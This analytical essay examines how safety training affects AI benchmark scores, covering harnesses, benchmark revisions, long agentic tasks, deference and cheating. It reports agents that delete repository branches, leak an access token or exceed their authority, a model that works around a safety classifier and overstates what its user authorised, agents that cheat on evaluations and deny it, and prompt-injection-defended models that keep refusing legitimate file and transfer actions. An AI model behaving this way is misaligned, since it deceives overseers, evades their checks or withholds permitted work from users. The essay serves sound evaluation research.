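Going from low to maximum reasoning effort added 45 points to Astra's score with the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter, so the effect of effort on this test depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, so more effort does not always help. The adapter scores are so close to the ceiling that a moderate loss of ability would hardly show. The Standard scores leave more room to detect such a loss, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes.

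By November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Here are the best scores of both versions:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 100% |

When both versions were tested under the same conditions, the new one gained 7.6 points or 0.1, depending on the condition. Comparing the old model's Standard score with the new model's adapter score would show a gain of 37 points, while comparing the old model's adapter score with the new model's Standard score would show a loss of 30. Someone could cite any of these figures in an argument about how much the safety training between the two versions hurt performance.

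Mixed comparisons of this kind are easy to make by accident. OpenAI's announcement of the September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% and also calls it "our most aligned model". That score is 92 points above Sol's official 7.8%, but 37 of those points are the difference between Astra's own scores on different harnesses. The other 55 are a real and very large improvement on the Standard harness. Readers could learn this the same day from ARC Prize's table or later from The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

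### Memory and time limits

Hardware can affect a coding agent's score, unlike a model's answers to exam questions, because the agent has to install software and run its own programs, which can crash if the machine is too small. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an Anthropic engineering article, reports a statistically significant gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). That is larger than the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

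Anthropic compared six configurations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. If the tester enforces exactly that amount, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well. Allowing up to about three times the recommendation mainly prevents these accidental failures. Beyond that, the extra resources help agents solve problems they could not solve before, presumably because more demanding methods become practical. No setting is therefore neutral, because a strict limit rewards economical solutions while a generous one rewards a somewhat different skill.

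*Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* concludes that readers should be sceptical of differences below three points unless the tester has documented the configuration. Many disputed alignment taxes are about that size. Scores vary even when the setup doesn't change. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

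Sometimes part of the test doesn't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

Time and memory limits can also change how safety training affects scores. If the training makes an agent check its permissions more often, and the checks add ten minutes to a job, some jobs it would have finished will count as failures under a strict time limit. Under a generous limit, the agent loses no points, although its work takes longer and costs more. Both results would be correct, so a developer would have to decide which limit is closer to its customers' working conditions.

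Benchmark designers can reduce the effect of testing conditions on scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has longer time limits than earlier versions and more memory and processing power for the tasks that need it. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 on this version, compared with 51.8% on the public leaderboard. For Fable 5, the figures are 42.0% and 44.5%. Anthropic considers these differences within the noise, although it says that which company hosts the test environments may still affect a few tasks.

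### New editions of old tests

Fable 5's score halved between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the improved version 4.0, although the model had not become any worse. So if a new model was tested on one version and its predecessor on the other, their scores do not show how the two models compare.

Benchmark makers have good reasons for revising their tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Fable 5.1 still scored 81.2% on it, so a model can evidently pass some of the broken tasks. Reviewers flagged 31 of the 71 physics problems in CritPt as ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted, and Anthropic had experts correct them. Anthropic also had to replace the judge for DRACO, a test of research reports, with Claude Opus 4.6 because the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available. The choice of judge can move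 DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although it doesn't change the order of the systems.

Benchmark revisions can make published scores useless for comparing releases. Anthropic warns that its results on CursorBench 3.2.0 are not comparable with those in its earlier cards. Its September card uses version 1.1 of FrontierCode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists FrontierCode 2.0 among the tests in OpenAI's November announcement.

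When a benchmark changes, developers can keep scores comparable by running the old model on the new edition. Anthropic did this for OSWorld 2.0 after the benchmark's creators corrected some tasks. Under the same conditions, Fable 5 earned 72.9% of the available credit and Fable 5.1 earned 77.9%, so the five-point rise is a fair measure of net progress between the two. This approach doesn't help anyone compare Fable 5.1 with a model that its developer has since withdrawn.

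### The FrontierCode case

The two Fable models also show that the effort setting can change which model scores higher. On the extended version of FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead of Fable 5 at low and medium effort but behind at the three higher settings. Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort and 64.9% for Fable 5 at extra-high effort, a comparison that is fair in one sense because each figure is that model's best.

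The reason is Fable 5.1's habit of making unrequested edits at high effort, which FrontierCode counts as failures. A simplified formula shows why the score can fall while the model gets better at solving the problem. Let $r$ be the share of tasks that the model solves correctly and $q$ the share of those solutions that contain a stray edit. Leaving aside the finer criteria for code quality, the score is

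$$S = r\,(1 - q)$$

Suppose that at medium effort the model solves 70% of the tasks and 9% of its solutions contain a stray edit. The score is 63.7%. At maximum effort it solves 74%, but it has more time for unrequested improvements, and 18% of the solutions contain one. The score falls to 60.7%. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Anthropic's account.)

A reader who saw only the two best scores might conclude that new safety training had lowered Fable 5.1's score by about a point, even though such training should make stray edits rarer.

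A fix for the stray edits would be just as easy to misread. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief and to avoid unnecessary comments and documentation reduced them, but it reported scores without this instruction to follow the official test. In the invented example, if the instruction cut the share of maximum-effort solutions with a stray edit to 6%, the score would rise from 60.7% to 69.6%, although the model solved no more problems. If a later release came with the instruction built into its harness, outsiders would see the score rise by nine points and the model behave better, and some would surely call it a negative alignment tax.

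If Anthropic instead trained the next model to stay within scope, the gain would by definition be a negative tax, at least on FrontierCode, even though the model would have become more obedient rather than better at programming. No one can tell from the score alone whether a prompt or a training run produced the improvement.

DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, raises a similar problem because its hidden tests often assume one particular solution. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures, it found valid programs that had failed because they were more thorough than the task required, such as by checking inputs and raising errors. If safety training made a model more careful in this way, its score could fall without any loss of skill.

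### Hidden taxes and false ones

Better elicitation can completely hide a capability loss from safety training. The two settings that OpenAI switched on added 25 points to Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If a developer had introduced them together with safety training that lowered the score by 20 points, the score would still have risen by five points. This could happen without any dishonesty, because developers improve their harnesses all the time and naturally test a new model with the latest harness.

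The opposite error happens when a tester reuses prompts written for an older model. Suppose the old prompt tells the model to be thorough because the older model tended to skip steps. A newer model that is already thorough may respond by adding things nobody requested, which lowers its score. In the following invented example, the two models differ only in safety training.

| | Prompt tuned for the model without safety training | Prompt tuned for the model with it |
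|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 80 | 78 |
| With safety training | 76 | 80 |

With the first prompt the tax appears to be four points, and with the second it appears to be minus two. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, both score 80 and the tax is zero. This example has no bundling or statistical noise, so the disagreement comes entirely from the prompts, and even a perfect ablation would have the same problem.

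A developer's own estimate of the tax will probably be too low. The developer has good reason to spend weeks adjusting prompts and tools for a model it is about to sell, but much less reason to do so for a comparison model it will never release. If the comparison model scores below its real ability, the tax looks smaller than it is. The estimate could instead be too high in tests of dangerous capabilities, where testers work hard to get the best performance from a helpful-only model.

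### Whether fixed, independent tests solve the problem

One possible remedy is to have outsiders run every model through the same test in the same way. ARC Prize says this is the purpose of its Standard harness, which gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. An independent tester has no product to promote and can publish its harness, and a developer cannot quietly change the conditions between releases. Anyone who had used only the Standard scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have avoided the mistakes described above.

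The same testing conditions can suit one model better than another. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a situation they were not trained for. In response to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize said that it avoids provider-specific settings to be fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was mainly about whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked features already in Claude's interface.

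The later scores suggest that the choice of harness matters a great deal. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised the score of GPT-6.2 Astra by 30 points, GPT-6 Astra by 37, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 48, from 49.8% to 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal. A fixed harness therefore makes the comparison repeatable but not neutral. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, which seems right because they measure different things.

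Epoch AI describes a similar dilemma for independent testers. To measure current models at their best, testers need to use leading products such as Claude Code, which make the results harder to reproduce. A simple harness of their own is easier to keep fixed, but scores from it may understate what the models can do.

A harness that favours one company's models matters less for estimating an alignment tax than for a leaderboard. The safety-trained model and its counterfactual come from the same developer, use the same interface and share most of their training. If the harness lowers both scores by ten points, the difference between them stays the same. The harness distorts the estimate only if safety training changes how well a model works with it, as in the example with the two prompts.

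### Equal conditions or best effort

There are two ways to define the tax once the testing conditions are part of the formula. The first uses the same conditions for both models:

$$T_{\text{fixed}}(c) = S(M_{\text{without}}, c) - S(M_{\text{with}}, c)$$

The second gives each model the best conditions that testers can find in some agreed set $C$ of prompts, tools and settings:

$$T_{\text{best}} = \max_{c \in C} S(M_{\text{without}}, c) - \max_{c \in C} S(M_{\text{with}}, c)$$

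The fixed version suits a customer who has built a system around one model and does not want to change it. If safety training makes the model perform worse with the customer's existing prompts, the customer experiences that loss even if a different prompt would recover it. The best-effort version is closer to the definition of the alignment tax as lost capability, because a loss that disappears with a better prompt is not a loss of capability. A developer deciding whether to train its next model for deference should mainly want the best-effort figure, since the developer can rewrite its own prompts before release.

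A best-effort comparison is fair only if both models get the same range of prompts and settings, number of attempts and budget. Matching the effort labels is not enough, because two models set to "high" may do very different amounts of work. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 cost roughly half as much per task as Fable 5 at low, medium and high effort. The top setting can also decide a ranking. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index only at maximum effort, and that at the next setting down it ties with its rivals at 62. It is therefore better to plot each model's score against its cost, which also shows how much extra computing the safety-trained model would need to catch up, as Leike proposed.

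Choosing the best of many results also favours lucky ones. If a tester tries ten equally good settings, and each measured score has an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. If both models are tested with ten settings, most of this error cancels out when their scores are compared. A tester can avoid the error by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and measuring the final scores on another.

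A developer that has run both models under every setting in $C$ can calculate both versions of the tax from the same results. If the fixed tax is at most $t$ points under every setting, the best-effort tax is also at most $t$, because the safety-trained model is at most $t$ points behind under the setting that is best for the counterfactual model. But a low best-effort tax doesn't guarantee a low fixed tax. In the example with two prompts, the best-effort tax is zero, but a customer who kept the first prompt would lose four points.

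## Costs on agentic and long tasks that standard tests leave out

A developer could match the testing conditions perfectly and still miss a loss that appears only on tasks its tests leave out. Long tasks are the obvious place to look for such a loss. An agent that migrates a database or books a trip repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command, then reads the result and chooses the next action, whereas an exam question is more like a single step.

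### How small losses grow over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing all $n$ steps is then $p^n$. The table compares two invented models, one that gets 99.9% of steps right and one that gets 99.7% right after safety training.

| Steps in the job | Without safety training | With safety training | Gap in points |
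|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 50 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| 200 | 82% | 55% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 32 |

To detect this loss reliably, a developer would need about 7,800 single steps or about 43 jobs of 200 steps each. Those jobs contain about 8,600 steps in total, so the long test doesn't save any work. It is more practical, though, because benchmarks with a few dozen long tasks exist, while most people would see a test of 7,800 questions that a frontier model almost never gets wrong as a waste of money.

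A test can also be too long to show the gap clearly. In this example, the gap peaks at nearly 39 points at around 550 steps, then shrinks on longer jobs because neither model finishes many of them.

### Errors that agents can repair, and errors that cluster

Both assumptions behind $p^n$ are doubtful. Real agents often notice a mistake, because a program crashes or a file turns out to be missing, and try something else. Let $e$ be the error rate per step and $\rho$ the share of errors that the agent repairs. The chance of finishing is then

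$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-\rho)\bigr)^n$$

If both models repair 90% of their errors, they finish 98% and 94% of the 200-step jobs, and the gap falls from 27 percentage points to 4.

Current agents very likely make many mistakes on long tasks and fix them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 failed outright in only 5% of trials on FrontierSWE v2, which has 20-hour tasks. If an agent took one step a minute and every error was fatal, a 5% failure rate would require fewer than one error in 20,000 steps, which is unlikely.

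However, safety training could also affect how often a model repairs its errors. Suppose two models make errors on 0.3% of steps, but one repairs 90% of them while the other, which has learned to give up when something looks wrong, repairs only half. The first would finish 94% of 200-step jobs and the second 74%. Both would score 99.7% on single steps, so a test made up of single-step questions would not distinguish them, however many questions it had.

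Errors also cluster in particular jobs. A model with an average error rate of 0.3% per step might get every step wrong in three jobs out of a thousand and make no mistakes in the others. It would then finish 99.7% of the jobs, however long they were. If no job ever contained two errors, it would finish only 40% of the 200-step jobs. If errors were independent, it would finish 55%. The all-or-nothing results on Terminal-Bench-Science suggest that real failures cluster a good deal. The 27-point gap therefore illustrates how a hidden drop in performance could arise, but it is not a reliable estimate of one.

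### The Autonomy Tax experiment

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, looked for such a cost in real models. They studied training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails or web pages. An agent that follows these instructions is obeying a stranger, so this training is one way to keep an agent within its authority.

The tests covered three versions of the training. StruQ uses tags to separate trusted instructions from other text and fine-tunes the model on 50,000 pairs of harmless and attacking examples. SecAlign trains the model on 30,000 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, to prefer the safe one. Meta SecAlign is Meta's own model of this kind.

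Each agent then attempted 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, with a limit of ten steps per task. The tasks were harmless, but at each step Li and Zhao added an attack-like phrase to what the agent read with 30% probability. A first step was valid if the software could carry it out.

| Starting model | Added training | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Change in points |
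|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | −6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | −36.1 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | −49.5 |

After the training, Mistral completed one task, down from 49. According to Li and Zhao, defences of this kind wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests on single-turn tests. A developer that ran only those tests would have concluded that the training did almost no harm to the model's performance.

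Most of the failures did not come from small errors adding up. When Li and Zhao asked the models to find a quarterly report in the documents folder, the original Llama listed the files and found it in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for that, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. In another task, the SecAlign version of Mistral checked a bank balance correctly and then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer. The software treats a refusal as a temporary fault and retries, which doesn't help when the cause of the refusal hasn't changed.

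The validity of the first step predicted task completion poorly. Scaling each original model's completion rate by the share of valid first steps would have predicted completion rates of 20% for StruQ on Llama and 28% for SecAlign on Mistral. The actual rates were 80.4% and 1.0%, so a single-step test would have ranked the two in the wrong order. StruQ's first actions were mostly malformed, which Llama could apparently correct on a second try, while SecAlign's refusals tended to recur.

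### How much the completion rates show

Defense training raised the share of tasks on which models ran out of steps from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral with SecAlign and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama. Both increases are large, but the study's abstract reports a larger one, from 13% for the original models to 99% for the defended ones, because it compares the original Llama with the defended Mistral.

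The meaning of "completed" is less clear. One passage of the paper defines completion as finishing with a correct result, but in another, the software accepts a finish even if the answer is wrong. The numbers fit the looser meaning better. In every row, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%. If completion required a correct answer, these small models never finished with a wrong one in 679 attempts, which seems unlikely.

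The StruQ version of Llama completed 40 tasks within two steps but made a valid first move on only 22. In at least 18 cases, therefore, its first move failed and its second ended the task, so it can't have used any tools. Very few of the tasks could be done without them.

Completion seems to measure whether an agent stopped before its ten steps ran out, so the loss of useful work is hard to estimate. With SecAlign, Mistral can have done at most one task correctly. If the original Mistral got only 10 of its 49 completed tasks right, the training reduced correct work by about 10 points rather than 49.5.

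The one-point drop for Meta SecAlign is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is a single task out of 97, and the minimum detectable effect with that many tasks is about 14 points. Meta also built this model on Llama-3.1-8B, while Li and Zhao compared it with the older Llama-3-8B. If the newer model would have completed 95% of the tasks without the training, then the training lowered completion by nine points. When Li and Zhao marked everything the agent read from its tools as untrusted, as Meta intended, the model completed 89.7% of the tasks, three points more than the baseline.

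Li and Zhao did not fine-tune a version of each model on the same amount of ordinary text for comparison. Fine-tuning a small model on tens of thousands of narrow examples can damage its tool use whatever the examples are about, so some of the loss may have little to do with safety.

Even so, a fall from 49 completions to one is far too large to be noise, and it happened with a method that seemed to do little harm on single questions. This is good evidence that the hidden loss of performance in the coverage premise can occur. It is much weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in a frontier model, which is far more capable and gets safety training together with a great deal of practice at using tools. The difference between SecAlign and Meta SecAlign also suggests that the loss depends heavily on how the training is done.

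### Deference on a test with nobody to answer

Most agent benchmarks have no user, which puts a deferential model at a disadvantage. On FrontierCode, for example, the agent works from a single description of the issue, with no human intervention. If it asks for permission to proceed, it gets no reply and probably fails.

Suppose a model would solve a share $s$ of the tasks if it never paused, and it stops to ask on a share $q$ of them. If the tasks on which it asks are no harder than the others, its score when nobody answers is

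$$S_{\text{alone}} = s\,(1 - q)$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks ($s$) when it doesn't stop to ask the user a question, but it stops to ask on 15% of tasks ($q$), and the test counts those as failures. The score is then 68%, which looks like an alignment tax of 12 points. But the model is as able as before, and its score would return to 80% if a user answered each question.

Only some of those questions are worth asking. If a third of them come before a risky action and the rest concern routine work, better training could remove the routine ones and raise the score to 76%. The model would still lose the last four points for behaviour that the developer wanted.

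In real use, asking before acting has a benefit that the benchmark doesn't measure. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took too much initiative. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to run migrations on a production database. Asking first would have taken a minute. On a benchmark, the agent works in a disposable copy of a computer, and a reckless deletion doesn't lower its score unless someone wrote a test for it.

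Users report similar problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions (a report can have several labels). Nobody has verified the reports, and about 41% describe no real damage. The collection has no category for agents that ask too much, so it can't show whether that is more or less common than overeagerness.

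The test without a user is still realistic for many customers, who start a long job in the evening and expect to find it finished in the morning. If the agent stops at nine o'clock to ask about a file name, the job waits until morning. For these customers the 12 points are a real loss of service, even though the model has lost no ability. A customer who watches the agent and answers at once loses almost nothing, so the effect of deference depends on the deployment as well as the model.

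### How often agents ask, refuse or stop early

Developers have begun describing these habits, mostly without numbers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done. It may list the remaining work, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. The guide also covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need, hold back routine work, or report a nearby problem in the code without fixing it.

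Fable 5.2's habit of reporting a problem without fixing it is the opposite of Fable 5.1's stray edits on FrontierCode. This habit would raise Fable 5.2's score on a test that penalises such edits and lower it on a test that requires an agent to fix whatever it finds, without any change in programming ability.

Anthropic's guide suggests adding text to the model's instructions, such as a request not to stop while work remains. If this works, a better prompt would recover much of the performance lost to early stopping under a fixed prompt, but not for customers who never read the guide. It is also unclear how much of the early stopping comes from safety training. A model may stop early because it learned from short conversations, or because a low effort setting leads it to do less work.

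At least one OpenAI release has moved in the other direction, toward less restraint. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. Such an agent will sometimes finish a job where a more careful one would have stopped, so weaker restraint could account for part of any rise in its benchmark scores. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. This comparison is also bundled, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The claim is also about how the model responds to requests, not whether it pauses partway through a job.

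Weak restraint can raise a benchmark score. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's sibling, inside the company, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to complete the user's task. In some cases it overstated what the user had authorised. These workarounds made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A benchmark that looks only at the result would give the model credit for each successful workaround, and training that removed the behaviour would leave the agent stuck at the broken check.

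Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call the alignment tax of agents an artifact of bad scoring. Evaluators usually record only whether an agent refused or complied, which conflates whether it did the job with whether it resisted manipulation. This score also leaves out whether the agent used more authority than the user had granted. They propose scoring competence, restraint and resistance separately. They cite evidence that models are weak on restraint, including a study in which models held back in under 1.5% of cases and otherwise tended to use more authority than the task required.

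Separate scores would help a developer see whether a lower total came from lost skill or from more caution. A drop in the competence score after safety training would still be a real loss, which seems to be what happened in the experiment in *The Autonomy Tax*. The 1.5% figure also limits what we can conclude from claims that the loss is near zero. If today's models hardly ever hold back, their scores reflect very little of the performance lost to deference, and they don't show how much a developer would lose by training for much more of it.

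Whether a model stops when told is even harder to measure, because ordinary benchmarks never tell an agent to stop. An obedient model and a disobedient one can therefore get the same score. Training a model to stop when told would affect the score only through side effects, for instance if the model started giving up whenever it saw an error message.

### Cheating, where a lower score can be an improvement

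Safety training can also lower a score by making a model more honest. Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, by looking up the answer or tampering with the program that grades them. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

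Let $h$ be the share of tasks that a model solves honestly and $c$ the share that it passes by cheating, so that its score is $h + c$. The apparent tax is then

$$T_{\text{score}} = (h_{\text{without}} - h_{\text{with}}) + (c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}})$$

Only the first bracket can be a loss of ability. The second is the cheating that the training removed.

Cheating can greatly inflate scores on agentic tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises in which success means finding a secret piece of text, and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Cheating inflated individual models' results by up to five times.

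If a developer trained an average model from this group to stop cheating and changed nothing else, its score would fall by up to 15.4 points, or by less if the model then solved some of those exercises properly. Anyone who read that drop as an alignment tax would mistake a loss of points gained by cheating for a loss of skill. Conversely, a new release that cheats more than the old one can lose ability and still score higher.

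Kouremetis found that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions not to cheat. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models cheating in a separate test on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

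Models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA.

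| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a developer reduced cheating from Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate to Gemini 4 Neon's, and a quarter of the cheats on some benchmark had turned a failure into a pass, the score would drop by almost 14 points from this change alone. However, Gray Swan counts more than attempts to fool a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent exceeded its authority, which shows how much that problem overlaps with cheating.

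The table again compares releases, and also companies, so it doesn't prove that models can be made honest without losing capability, even though some of the strongest models are at the top. OpenAI's models may cheat less because of training that also reduced their capability in some way, or because more capable models can solve more tasks without cheating.

Cheating rates also depend on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen other agents' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The same safety training could therefore appear to reduce performance very little when an agent works alone and a great deal when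 it works in a team, because there was more cheating to remove.

Developers can correct for this by checking the runs and marking cheated passes as failures. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. If developers apply the same correction to both models, the second bracket disappears, except for cheats the reviewer missed.

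### What current agentic suites cover

Standard tests no longer leave out agentic and long tasks altogether. Most of the 13 benchmarks in Anthropic's September summary for Fable 5.1 require an agent to work through a task with tools, and some of the tasks are very long. FrontierSWE v2 includes translating a large physics program from Fortran to Rust and building a graphics renderer that can run a flight simulator. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a finished program without its source code and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The original programs include SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

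Results on these tests rule out safety training having severely impaired frontier agents. A loss as large as the one Li and Zhao found in Mistral would show up in the scores, since an agent that refused to open files would score close to zero. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of Fable 5 at 0.48, and the median task score rose from 0.41 to 0.56. On the 166 ProgramBench tasks that Anthropic used, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, against 86.3% for Fable 5.

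Long-task benchmarks do not measure a moderate performance loss from safety training, because they compare successive releases, and a loss shared by both models would cancel out. Longer tasks make a loss larger and easier to see, but only if the models being compared differ in it. Testing another model on FrontierSWE v2 can also take up to 3,400 hours of agent time, since the benchmark has 34 tasks with five trials each, and each trial can last 20 hours.

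No test suite covers the longest jobs that developers now advertise. In November, Anthropic announced that its new models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. This shows that the models can still sustain very long work after safety training, but one success can't show whether a model without that training would have needed 20 hours or 40.

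Most agentic suites don't include a user. They test whether an agent can work alone for a long time, but seldom whether it asks questions at the right moment, accepts a correction halfway through and then finishes the job. A test with a simulated user who answers questions, changes the instructions and occasionally says no would let a deferential model earn back the points it loses by pausing. It would also show how many of the model's questions wasted the user's time.

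Developers can find it hard to know in advance which situations to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access and built new evaluations from them before letting some staff use the model again. If the old tests missed the situations where the model should have held back, they would not have measured how holding back affects its score either.

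## What experiments that change only the safety training have found

An experiment that changes only the safety training can measure its effect on benchmark scores without using scores from model releases. This is the best reply to the argument against claims that the effect is near zero. Researchers have run such experiments for years, mostly on small open models. Their estimates range from a loss of 31 points to a small gain.

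### Early results

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests. OpenAI reduced the losses by continuing some pretraining on ordinary text during the RLHF stage. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that small models lost capability after RLHF but large ones did not.

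Lin and colleagues then studied the trade-off between reward, which measures how well a model satisfies the preferences it is trained on, and forgetting. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The remedy that worked best was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

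$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0 the model keeps all its old skills and learns nothing new, and with $\lambda$ at 1 it gets the full effect of RLHF, including the forgetting.

All three studies measured RLHF as a whole, so they don't isolate the alignment tax. Later experiments come closer by adding only safety examples to a finished model. These experiments provide little evidence that a loss is inevitable, although the survey defines the safety tax as one that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause.

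### A thousand safety examples with very different costs

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, separately on two data sets, using 1,000 safety examples and five passes through them each time. Every example in DirectRefusal has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought about harmful requests.

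| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. The safety training took ten minutes on eight H200 chips.

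The examples probably taught the model to stop thinking early, whatever the question. Huang and colleagues did not train a version on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the refusals and how much from the short thoughts. Other results in the study suggest that a model can lose capability without becoming safer. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

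The seven-point average loss from SafeChain on s1.1-32B is less certain than the loss from DirectRefusal. AIME has only 30 questions, and the model got three more of them wrong, which accounts for almost half of the drop.

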